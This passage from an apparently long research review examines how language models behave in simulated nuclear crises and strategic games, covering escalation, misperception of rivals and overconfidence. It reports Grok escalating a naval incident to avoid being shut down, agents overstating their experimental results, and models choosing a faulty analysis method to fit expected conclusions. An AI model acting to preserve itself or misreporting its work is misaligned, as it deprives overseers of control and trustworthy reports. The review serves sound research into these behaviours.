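But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the games without them. In one, Payne told the players that the opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, defeat meant the end of the regime, and Payne told the players that "all options must be considered". He accepts that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. In earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back, which is some evidence that the deadline mattered. A proper test would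 run each scenario many times both with and without a deadline.

All-out nuclear war happened three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it deliberately by the fourth turn of a first-strike game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident. Payne had built in accidents to imitate technical failures and disobeyed orders. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. In one game GPT-5.2 chose to give a final nuclear warning, one step below all-out war. In the other it chose several tactical strikes, three steps below, and described them as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident turned each choice into an attack on the enemy's cities. Some footnotes in Payne's paper wrongly list all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice.

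Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Only the side that suffered one knew it was unintended. Payne prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, but none did.

### Concessions that no model made

Eight of the 30 actions were conciliatory, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to proposing a ceasefire, pulling back troops and surrendering completely. No model chose any of them in about 650 decisions, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return all its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times.

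After nuclear-level actions, which include mere signalling, the opposing model de-escalated 25 per cent of the time. After actions at the tactical level or above, it did so 18 per cent of the time by one of Payne's counts and 14 per cent by another. The models de-escalated only by choosing a milder form of pressure, and none made a concession. Payne calls the absence of concessions "somewhat alarming". The game's rules make it less surprising, because a player who made a concession would lose territory that turn to any opponent who didn't. A model might also have expected one concession to invite further demands. Still, it is striking that models trained to be helpful and harmless never proposed a ceasefire.

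### Asking one question at a time

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) compared the actions that different models recommended in the same foreign-policy scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Gemini 1.5 Pro-002 and Qwen2 72B were significantly more escalatory than the others. Models also often recommended less escalation and less intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

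*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), published in December 2026, is a larger benchmark that deals only with nuclear policy. The AI company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, built it from 151 scenarios by two specialists in international security. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed country faces a crisis, and the model recommends one of five courses: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. The others concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers changed the country and added sentences to the scenarios to produce 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. The newest models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

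In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of its answers.

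These rates look very different from Payne's, even though both studies tested GPT-5.2. Part of the gap arises because Jensen and colleagues count answers, while Payne counts games in which something happened at least once. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 32 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of such games would include one (1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48). That is still well below Payne's rate. The benchmark also has no opponent who retaliates, no territory to lose and no last turn.

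The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a simulation runs each scenario only once, as many do, its results may therefore reflect chance as well as the model's tendencies. This also applies to Payne's 21 games.

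Claude was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Having to choose from a list of options may have increased such refusals. When the researchers repeated a sample of the arms-control questions and let models reject every option, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperation with conditions. In the crisis scenarios, models rejected every option in 19 per cent of answers.

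The choice of country had a larger effect than wording meant to add pressure. Averaged across models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, the lowest of any country. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and by about 4 for GPT-5.2. In the earlier benchmark, models recommended more escalation to the United States than to China or Russia. The two results seem to conflict, but a model could be readier to recommend conventional force to the United States than to other countries while being less ready to recommend nuclear threats, and the two benchmarks tested different models.

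Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using the results to rank models by their fitness to support nuclear decisions. The warning is sensible because no human experts answered the same questions and nobody knows the right answers.

The language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends escalation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model advised the only nuclear-armed country in a competition for a fictional resource. The model chose only the final move, after nine rounds of rising tension. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but gave answers within the game. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

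### Newer models

Few simulations have used models released since the middle of 2026. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes informal tests of five: Claude Sonnet 5.5 and versions of GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi. In one test, the model led a country that could save 1,000 of its own civilians only by destroying a missile battery hidden in an enemy city. When the strike would kill three enemy civilians for each citizen saved, Claude and GPT always refused. When it would kill 30 for each citizen saved, Grok still struck in 41 per cent of cases and Mistral in 31 per cent.

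When the strike would kill as many people as it saved, Claude Sonnet 5.5's choice depended on the enemy's nationality. It struck in none of 32 trials when the civilians at risk were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company, did not show this pattern, so results from one model do not necessarily hold for its whole family, let alone for language models in general.

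Another test put an AI system in charge of responding to a minor naval incident in which nobody had died. It could protest, or mobilise at a 10 per cent risk of war. All five models protested every time. Fitoussi then added that parliament would shut the system down that night if it de-escalated again. Four models still protested in almost every trial, but Grok mobilised in 299 of 300. Grok still mobilised when Fitoussi raised the risk of war to 60 per cent.

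In the last test, each model led a country and could de-escalate, hold steady, escalate or annihilate its opponent. Fitoussi set the points so that striking scored higher whatever the other side did, but both sides would score far lower if both struck than if both cooperated. Mistral launched a nuclear strike even when the opponent had made no threats. These tests are a blogger's experiments with simple scenarios and strong incentives, so they provide little evidence of how often such models would escalate elsewhere. They show that large differences between models have persisted into late 2026.

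### Escalation without error

A model can escalate without misjudging anything. Suppose a player is behind on the last turn of Payne's contest for mineral rights. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing, and a nuclear strike subtracts 30 from the attacker's payoff but gives it an even chance of winning. Striking is worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20, and holding back is worth nothing. If the same player had ten turns left and a 40 per cent chance of recovering by conventional means, holding back would be worth 40, so the player would wait. The deadline changes the player's choice, but its beliefs about its opponent are the same in both cases and may be correct.

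Mistral's strike in Fitoussi's game similarly followed from the points on offer. Grok's escalation was related to its goal. It mentioned its own survival in its private reasoning in 93 per cent of cases, and in one it wrote, "To remain in command, I will choose escalation." This is a disturbing goal for an AI system, but it doesn't involve a mistake about the other country. In Payne's first-strike scenario, the briefing supplied the belief that the enemy was about to attack, so Gemini could conclude that it should strike first without misreading its opponent.

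A high rate of escalation is evidence of a cognitive bias only if it is higher than good judgement would recommend. Jensen and colleagues make this point about the differences they found between countries. For example, Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a model that recommends nuclear threats to Pakistan more often than to India may be reflecting Pakistan's actual policy.

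A model can show restraint and still misperceive its opponents. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly held back but expected its opponents to act more mildly than they did. Claude made the most accurate forecasts of the three models but reached the level of tactical nuclear use in more games than either of the others.

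## Do language models misjudge their opponents?

The forecasts in Payne's games are a rough test of whether language models overestimate a rival's hostility, which is the error the spiral model describes. The clearest error was the opposite one, with GPT-5.2 expecting its rivals to be milder than they were.

### Forecasts in Payne's games

For each forecast, Payne subtracted the predicted action's value on the escalation scale from the value of the action the rival took. A positive result means the model expected too little aggression, and a negative one means it expected too much. The average size of these errors measures a model's accuracy. Their average with the signs kept, or lean, shows whether the model tended to err in one direction. From these two averages, one can calculate how much of the error came from expecting too little aggression and how much from expecting too much.

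| Model | Forecasts | Average error | Part from mild forecasts | Part from harsh forecasts | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 190 | 85 | 39.5 | 45.5 | −6 |
| GPT-5.2 | about 280 | 97 | 70 | 27 | +43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 180 | 149 | 47 | 102 | −55 |

Most of GPT-5.2's error came from underestimating its opponents' aggression, while most of Gemini's came from overestimating it. Gemini's tendency to overestimate is the closest match in these games to the misperception described by the spiral model, and Payne suggests that it may explain why Gemini responded so aggressively to apparent threats.

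Payne's main text presents the average errors as results from the games without a deadline, but the appendix gives the same figures for all 21 games. The appendix is probably right, because the counts in the table add up to about 650, and the 21 games together produced 658 forecasts (two in each of 329 turns).

Payne also reports an "optimism bias" of 135 points for GPT-5.2, 172 for Claude and 179 for Gemini. These figures average only the forecasts that were too mild, so they could not have been negative. Gemini has the largest figure even though its forecasts leaned towards expecting too much aggression. If the figures cover the same forecasts as the table, they imply that GPT-5.2 expected too little aggression about half the time (70 ÷ 135), and Claude and Gemini about a quarter of the time.

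A few large misses account for much of GPT-5.2's average underestimate of 43 points. In 11 per cent of its forecasts, the rival's action was at least 200 points above the prediction, and these forecasts contribute at least 22 of the 43 points. The scale makes such misses likely near the top, where a forecast that is one step off can be wrong by 150 points, while one step near the bottom is often worth 10.

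Accidents probably contributed too. They happened on 46 turns and always made an action more violent, so even a model that read its rival's intentions perfectly would have seemed to expect too little aggression. If each accident added 150 points, accidents would account for about 10 points of lean. (This assumes that Payne scored forecasts against the action after the accident, as some of the footnotes suggest.)

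The models also faced different rivals. Claude often went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved, so a model that believed its announcements would have underestimated how far it would go. GPT-5.2 played Claude six times. A player that is deceived has misperceived its rival but is not necessarily biased. However, each player could see what its rival had announced and done over the last five turns, and Payne finds that Claude's rivals failed to adjust. A fairer comparison would have every model forecast the same recorded opponent.

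It is unclear whether GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline because it underestimated its rivals' aggression. Payne describes the model as repeatedly expecting them to hold back, which would be a misperception, but elsewhere says it forecast their aggression precisely and chose restraint anyway. That would be a preference for avoiding escalation, which better forecasts would not change.

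In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2's rivals misjudged it in turn. In one game, Claude was close to victory with two turns left. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude took as a sign that its resolve was weakening. Claude predicted a nuclear test, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won. In another game, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as bluffs just before it launched several tactical nuclear strikes. Both models had learned to expect restraint from GPT-5.2 and gave too little weight to the deadline, which gave GPT-5.2 more reason to escalate. People who explain a rival's behavior by its character usually end up too suspicious, but here the same habit led the models to underestimate the danger.

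There is some sign that models also tend to predict limited escalation outside games. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) had models assess the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict using only what was known at each point. They first predicted rapid containment and later described a wider and more exhausting conflict. They were less reliable on politically ambiguous questions involving several parties than on economic and logistical ones. But the models were assessing the conflict from outside, with no stake in it, and one conflict can't show whether they generally predict too little escalation.

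Payne's forecasts also differ slightly from what the spiral model describes, because they concern a rival's next action rather than its motives. A language model might correctly predict that a frightened rival will mobilise and still wrongly attribute the mobilisation to a desire for conquest.

The briefings also make it hard to say what an accurate view of the rival's motives would have been. Payne told one side that its opponent was ideologically driven, erratic and dangerously willing to take risks, and told the other that it faced an imperialist power bent on keeping its global dominance. A model's judgment that its rival was hostile may simply reflect its briefing.

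Claude did question one such briefing, in the first-strike scenario, noting that confidence in the intelligence about an imminent attack was only moderate. It opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. Three turns later it suggested that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations as plans for an attack, and again chose to de-escalate. Its opponent, Gemini, also de-escalated, after which Claude gradually increased the pressure and won. But Claude did not always de-escalate when it recognised a spiral. In a game against itself, it described a dangerous spiral and then chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, because it thought that backing down would encourage every other rival.

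### Accidents, projection and blame

Payne reports that players could not tell their rivals' accidents from intended moves and treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, psychologists' term for the tendency to explain a rival's conduct by its character.

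Whether it was an error to assume that a rival escalated on purpose depends on the rival. Suppose that one nuclear-level action in ten goes wrong, and that a rival deliberately exceeds its announcements 65 per cent of the time, roughly as Claude did at those levels. When that rival goes further than announced, the chance that it was an accident is only 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.65), or about 15 per cent. For a rival that deliberately exceeds its announcements 10 per cent of the time, close to GPT-5.2's overall rate, the chance is about 53 per cent. It was therefore reasonable to assume that Claude had meant what it did, but much less reasonable to assume the same of GPT-5.2. Payne's example from Gemini is weak because Gemini was complaining that Claude had exceeded its stated intentions in four of the last five turns, and accidents are unlikely to explain that pattern.

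GPT-5.2 and Gemini both sometimes noted, after escalating by accident, that their rival might now think them unpredictable, and they planned to exploit this. Payne gives no example of a player considering that its rival's escalation might also have been an accident.

Payne also finds projection, in which a model assumes that its rival thinks as it does. When Claude escalated further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude either misjudged how others would react or couldn't control its own escalation. Claude's private reasoning suggests that it did so on purpose. Projection is a plausible explanation, but Payne illustrates it with quotations and doesn't count how often it occurred. One of the briefings also described the opposing leader as erratic, which could lead a model to mistake a deliberate strategy for a lack of control.

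*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the attribution error more systematically, though on ordinary work rather than crises. GPT-5.1 wrote 200 accounts of failed tasks with ambiguous causes. For example, a program might have timed out because of a slow server or bad code. A model then read each account twice, once as the agent that had done the work and once as an outside reviewer, and had to attribute the failure either to the agent or to an outside cause.

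Half of the accounts involved two AI agents working together. On these, the six models blamed circumstances when in the agent's role and blamed the agent when in the reviewer's role in 23 to 31 per cent of cases. They did the opposite in 3 to 10 per cent. If the models had simply been inconsistent, the two patterns should have been about equally common, so this is good evidence of a bias. But the models gave the same answer in both roles in most cases (61 to 74 per cent). On accounts involving a human user and an agent, GPT-5.1 showed the bias in only 5 per cent of cases, because it blamed the agent almost every time.

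The bias was also hard to remove by instruction. Li and colleagues report that telling agents to be objective usually produced defensive justifications. They had more success training a small model to state the view its role suggested, argue against it and then settle on an answer that fitted the evidence. On financial questions where the true cause of failure was known, this model identified that cause 71 per cent of the time, compared with 43 to 55 per cent for three larger models that reflected from both roles.

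However, an agent that blames a colleague's code is judging competence rather than hostility. Being assigned to review may also make the agent look for faults. The experiment makes it more plausible that a model would excuse its own escalation and condemn its rival's, but nobody has shown that the same bias appears in crises.

### Attacking without misjudging

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) may seem to offer stronger evidence of mutual fear. In each period of the game, two players independently chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played against a copy of itself. Chupilkin ran 320 games, 80 in each of four versions.

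In the basic version, the players did not know how long the game would last, and 65 per cent of games ended in war. Adding a third player raised the rate to 81.3 per cent. When the players knew the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. When they could send each other public messages, the rate fell to 42.5 per cent. The models differed just as much from one another. In the basic version, GPT-5 went to war in 19 of 20 games and Sonnet in none.

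Chupilkin describes the game as a security dilemma, but attacking is the better choice in any single period, whatever the other side does. In the prompt, the best outcome for a player was to attack while the other did nothing, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and, finally, being attacked while doing nothing. A player would have a reason to attack even if it knew its rival was perfectly peaceful, so an attack doesn't show whether the attacker overestimated its rival's hostility.

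Whether attacking was sensible over the whole game depends on whether the ranking of outcomes applies to the final result or to each period, which the prompt doesn't specify. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. If the ranking applies to the final result, attacking is always better. But if players collect points in every period, ten periods of peace are worth 30 points, and a successful attack in the first period is worth only 4. Restraint is then better on average even if a player thinks there is only a 4 per cent chance that its rival will stay peaceful. A first-period attack could therefore reflect greed, extreme distrust or a different reading of the rules.

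The timing makes misperception an even less likely explanation. In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, before either player had done anything the other could misread.

The players' stated reasons include fear of what a rival might do, but such caution doesn't require a belief that the rival is hostile. In one game, GPT-5 argued that attacking guaranteed it would "avoid the worst payoff". Other players wanted to test whether cooperation would work, and such reasoning made up about half of all entries in the basic version, compared with 28 per cent for precaution. These shares exaggerate how common cooperative reasoning was across games, because a game that stayed peaceful for ten periods produced ten times as many entries as one that ended in the first.

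The result for messages also does not show that talking corrected misperceptions. Players could not read each other's messages until the period after they were sent, yet 33 of the 34 wars in the version with messages began in the first period. Without messages, 51 wars began in the first period, so the drop must have come from players knowing that they would be able to communicate, or from the way the prompt described it. Messages may have helped to keep the peace after that, as players promised restraint and one proposed announcing any attack a period in advance. But games without messages also nearly always stayed peaceful if no war began in the first period.

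Models don't always strike first when they might fear an attack. In the strategy game in *Age of LLM* (2026), players launched missiles secretly, and no losing model fired pre-emptively, even when it had a working silo. The paper first called this a failure of deterrence but withdrew the label, because the losers had received no warning and a launch that missed would not have saved them. Their restraint may have been sound judgement.

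A game in which players score highest by cooperating with each other is closer to the situation of two states that want only to be safe. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) used one such game, the stag hunt. A player who hunts stag gets 4 points if enough others do the same and nothing otherwise, while a player who hunts hare always gets 2. The main setting had five players, at least three of whom had to hunt stag for it to succeed. A program secretly reversed some players' moves and gave the others a plausible false reason for each change. This resembles Payne's accidents, except that the same players had their moves reversed throughout, and a reversed move could look either more or less cooperative.

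The group succeeded in 97 per cent of rounds when the program reversed one player's moves, but in 12 per cent when it reversed four players' moves. With four players reversed, the players' original choices would have been enough for success in 78 per cent of rounds. Most of the drop therefore came directly from the reversed moves, although the players also became less cooperative after seeing others apparently abandon the hunt.

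This suggests that misread moves need not quickly destroy cooperation between models. If anything, the remaining honest player was often too trusting, since hunting stag is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least one half. However, the trials lasted at most four rounds, which left little time for suspicion to build. Hunting hare is also just a way of playing safe, so the other players had less reason to see a threat than they would if a neighbour seemed to be preparing an attack.

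### Mistaking retaliation for hostility

The closest existing test of a spiral is in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026). A small open model from DeepSeek played 250 games of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each 30 rounds long. In any one round, each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The opponent followed one of five fixed rules, such as always cooperating, always defecting or tit for tat (cooperating first, then copying the other player's last move). After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each rule.

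The model often misread tit for tat. As rounds of mutual defection accumulated, it increasingly concluded that the opponent always defected, so it kept defecting when cooperating would have produced a better result. It held the wrong belief at the end of almost half of its rounds against tit for tat. The model also expressed less confusion as the games went on, whether or not it was right.

This closely resembles the mistake a government makes in a spiral, when it treats a rival's response to its own arming as evidence of the rival's character. A tit-for-tat player never defects first, so every hostile move the model faced copied one of the model's own. The model could have tested this by cooperating once and checking the opponent's next move.

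The model did not always have the evidence it needed, however. It saw only the last ten rounds, and Das and Dube acknowledge that after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit for tat looks the same as a player who always defects. They also report that in 94.6 per cent of the rounds that ended with the wrong belief about tit for tat, the model had held the right one earlier in its reasoning. But a model that switches among a handful of possibilities will often reach the right one by chance.

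The model also defected for gain, not only in defense. Once it confidently predicted that an opponent would always cooperate, it usually began to defect because this earned more points. In one game it did so after seven rounds of mutual cooperation and never cooperated again. Its first defection against tit for tat may also have been an attempt to gain an advantage. The experiment captures only the later stage of a spiral, in which a player fails to see that it provoked the hostility it faces.

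### How readily do models see malice?

Hostile attribution is psychologists' term for the tendency to assume that someone meant harm when their behaviour is ambiguous. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) used language models to score people's answers to a standard questionnaire that measures this tendency. The results don't show how the models themselves would interpret ambiguous behaviour.

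The closest evidence suggests that language models see less malice than people do. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave models a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. The models rated how much duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm others had motivated the doctor, and Wu and Shi compared these ratings with those of two groups of people who had read the same story.

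On a six-point scale, Google's Gemma 4 12B rated the wish to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did. Four recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, also rated malice lower and concern for others higher than people did when the doctor reported the fraud. So did five models from an earlier study. Gemma rated a doctor who kept quiet lower than people did even for duty and concern for others, so the models' ratings weren't simply more favorable to everyone.

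Gemma's ratings did not seem to understate harmful or selfish motives. Wu and Shi trained simple statistical tools to detect each motive in the model's internal activity and compared the results with its ratings. The two did not differ significantly for the wish to harm or for self-interest. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the internal activity suggested.

For a second story, about an insurance employee, people and Gemma explained the employee's behaviour in their own words. Between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, depending on what the employee did. At most 1 per cent of Gemma's did, but that share rose to between 55 and 93 per cent when the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge.

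This last result matters most for simulated crises. Gemma rarely attributed malice without a reason but readily did so when given one, and the briefings in Payne's games contain many. A model that gives strangers the benefit of the doubt might not extend it to a country that its briefing calls imperialist. The stories also differ greatly from war, since they concern people who mostly do something admirable and the model has no stake in the outcome. They don't establish whether Gemma or people judged the characters correctly, because the characters are fictional and people may see more malice than there is.

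Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, studied what happens after agents come to feel threatened. They divided 25 agents with different personalities into two arbitrary groups in a virtual town and let them plan, meet and talk for three simulated days. Throughout each run, the researchers inserted statements into the agents' perceptions and memories. Depending on the run, these statements said that the agents felt physically threatened by the other group, said that the other group threatened their traditions, made both claims or denied both.

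Agents acted with more hostility when their safety or resources seemed threatened. Threats to traditions had a weaker effect, and almost none when safety or resources were also threatened. Friendly or neutral contact between the groups, which the researchers had not planned, reduced later hostility even though the threatening statements continued.

The experiment supports one link in the spiral, from perceived threat to hostile behavior. It can't show whether models exaggerate threats, because Abdurahman and colleagues told the agents that the other group was a threat and kept repeating it. An agent that learned from experience that the other group was harmless would soon read again that it was dangerous.

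### What would a real test look like?

Das and Dube recorded beliefs but used a game that rewards defection. Liu and colleagues used a game that rewards cooperation but did not ask players what they believed about each other. A direct test of the spiral model would record beliefs in a game that rewards cooperation and add players whose motives the researchers know.

Each of two agents would receive a private briefing stating that it wanted only security, and both would score highest if neither attacked. The briefings would not describe the rival's character or plans. The available moves would have to be ambiguous, such as placing air-defence missiles near a border, which protects a country but could also shield an invading army. Before each move, each agent would estimate how likely the other was to want to attack. It would also estimate how threatening it looked to the other, since a player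 in a spiral thinks its own arming does not look threatening.

Some games would need a real aggressor, because otherwise any suspicion would count as an error. Suppose the researchers gave agents the figures from the earlier example based on Kydd's argument, in which a state that sees its rival arm should put the chance that the rival is greedy at 46 per cent. If the models' estimates average 46 per cent, the models are judging correctly, even in the games where the rival turns out to be peaceful. If the estimates average 70 per cent, the models are too suspicious, which is the spiral's error. If they average 20 per cent, the models are too trusting, as GPT-5.2 seemed to be.

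Researchers should compare what agents say they believe with readings of their internal activity, as Wu and Shi did, to help reveal suspicions that a model has not stated. In one of Das and Dube's games, such a reading picked up the idea of exploitation about 600 tokens (word fragments) before the model's written reasoning mentioned it.

A consistent overestimate of a rival's hostility would produce a spiral only if it led an agent to arm and this made the rival overly suspicious in turn. To test this, researchers could pause half of the games midway and show each agent the other's true briefing, with proof that it was genuine. If these agents then stopped arming while those in the other games continued, mistaken beliefs had been sustaining the arms race. If they kept arming after learning that neither wanted to attack, the cause would have to be something else, such as fear of what the other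 might want later.

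## Are language models overconfident or partial to their own side?

Researchers have tested language models for overconfidence and several other biases that can push leaders towards war. Much of the evidence comes from debates, data analysis and legal summaries rather than crises.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 three-round debates among ten language models on six policy motions. After writing each speech, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on itself, an amount meant to represent its chance of winning. Only one side can win a debate, so accurate bets would average 50 even if one debater were much stronger than the other.

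The average opening bet, placed before either model had read anything by its opponent, was 72.9. By the last speech, the average had risen to 83.3. In 61.7 per cent of the debates, both sides' final bets were 75 or higher.

The models' rising confidence is harder to justify than their high initial confidence. A model that updates correctly will gain confidence in some debates and lose it in others, but its confidence shouldn't rise on average. Both sides had also read the same earlier speeches, so whatever made one side more confident should have made the other less confident.

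Under the earlier condition for a deal, two sides that each put their own chance of winning at w can settle only if the combined costs of war are at least 2w − 1 times the value of the prize. The table applies this condition to the average bets in four versions of the experiment. In the last three, each model debated a copy of itself and was told that its opponent was equally capable.

| Version | Opening bet | Closing bet | Combined costs needed for a deal, opening | Combined costs needed for a deal, closing |
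|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 46 | 67 |
| Same model | 64.1 | 75.2 | 28 | 50 |
| Same model, bets visible to both | 63.5 | 74.2 | 27 | 48 |
| Same model, told its chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0 | 14 |

In the running example, the prize is worth 100 and war costs the two sides 20 in total. Only models told that the odds were even could still have made a deal at the end, and their bargaining range would have been 6 wide instead of 20. If war had cost only 4 each, or 8 in total, these models would have fought too.

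Fey and Ramsay argue that an opponent's confidence is a reason to doubt one's own. In the version with visible bets, the models could see that their opponents also expected to win, yet their confidence rose almost as much as when the bets were private. But they had some reason to discount their opponents' bets, because a visible bet can be a bluff and some models did bet more than their private reasoning supported.

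A debate is a poor model of a war in other ways. It was unclear what winning meant, since the AI judges sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The models placed their opening bets after reading only their own speeches, whereas a general staff would normally have some information about both armies. The high bets may also partly reflect a habit of language, since people often say "about 70 per cent" when they mean "probably".

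The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and their confidence differed widely. In debates against copies of themselves, Gemini 2.0 Flash's opening estimate of its chance of winning was 43 per cent, and a small DeepSeek model's was 77 per cent. Human college debaters in an earlier study put their chances at 65 per cent on average, so the models were not much more overconfident than people, but their estimates varied far less than the debaters' did.

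When Prasad and Nguyen told models to think through why the opponent might win, confidence rose only from 67 to 70 during the debate. This prevented most of the increase, but both sides were still far too confident to reach a deal in the example. Telling models the true odds worked better, but nobody knows those odds in a crisis.

### Overstated results in newer models

Models from 2026 also exaggerate their own achievements. The research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent an AI training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and that the models overstated their results in their write-ups.

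In another Epoch test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). This is a single incident, and careless analysis would explain it as well as bias would.

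Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. Similarly, the Israeli participants thought less of a peace plan when they believed the other side had written it. But a model might prefer its own work because the same preferences guide both its writing and its judging, rather than out of loyalty. If so, two copies of one model might overrate each other's proposals in a negotiation, while two different models might underrate them.

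The condition for a deal depends on estimates of who would win, so none of these findings about inflated reports can be used in it. A model may also estimate its results accurately but overstate them because it has learned that readers like good news.

### Finding what one expects in the evidence

A government that asks an AI system who would win a war usually wants an answer based on the intelligence, not on the system's prior beliefs. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested whether agents can separate the two. The agents received 843 invented records of historical precedents, expert assessments and military simulations, and had to decide whether an attacker's chance of decisive success in 2028 was above 50 per cent. The true figure was 58 per cent. The same records described China attacking Taiwan in some runs, Turkey attacking Cyprus in others, and an unnamed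 state attacking an unnamed island in the rest. The agents forecast the outcome of a possible war and did not play the leader of any country.

Yang had separately asked the agents which of these attacks was likeliest to succeed, and all four rated Turkey's chances above China's. They then tended to report a higher probability for Turkey than for China from identical records. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose yes-or-no answers did not depend on the label. (This is the model that made the best attempt in Epoch's test and overstated it, so a model can have one of these faults without the other.)

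An analyst who knows that Taiwan is hard to invade may be right to use that knowledge. But the user doesn't know how much of the answer came from the records. If two rival governments consulted models with different prior beliefs, they could get conflicting forecasts from the same intelligence without knowing why.

Yang used a medical task to test whether agents went beyond relying on prior knowledge and chose methods for the results they gave. The agents had 20,000 invented patient records and had to judge whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labelled alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X". One faulty method adjusted for clinic visits and medication that came after the exposure. This method hid the harm in a data set where the exposure was harmful, and made the exposure look harmful in another where it was harmless. An agent that honestly thought the method suited vaccines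 but not alcohol should have used it for vaccines in both sets.

When the exposure was harmful, Claude Opus 4.8 based its answer on the faulty method in 66 per cent of the vaccine runs and 6 per cent of the alcohol runs. It never did so when the exposure was harmless and the same method would have made the vaccine look dangerous. GLM-5.2 used the method in 72 per cent of vaccine runs when the exposure was harmful. When the exposure was harmless, it used the method in none of the vaccine runs but still in 20 per cent of the alcohol runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed a weaker version of the pattern, and GPT-5.6 Sol never based its answer on the faulty method.

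The agents also kept working longer after an unexpected result. When a harmful exposure was labeled a vaccine, Claude ran about four times as many commands after first applying the correct method as when it was labeled alcohol.

Some of this extra checking is reasonable. Suppose an analysis gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If an agent thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a vaccine causes cancer, a finding that it does has a 68 per cent chance of being wrong. If the agent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that alcohol causes cancer, the same finding about alcohol has about a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. An agent unsure which of two methods is sound may also be right to treat a surprising result as evidence that it chose the wrong one.

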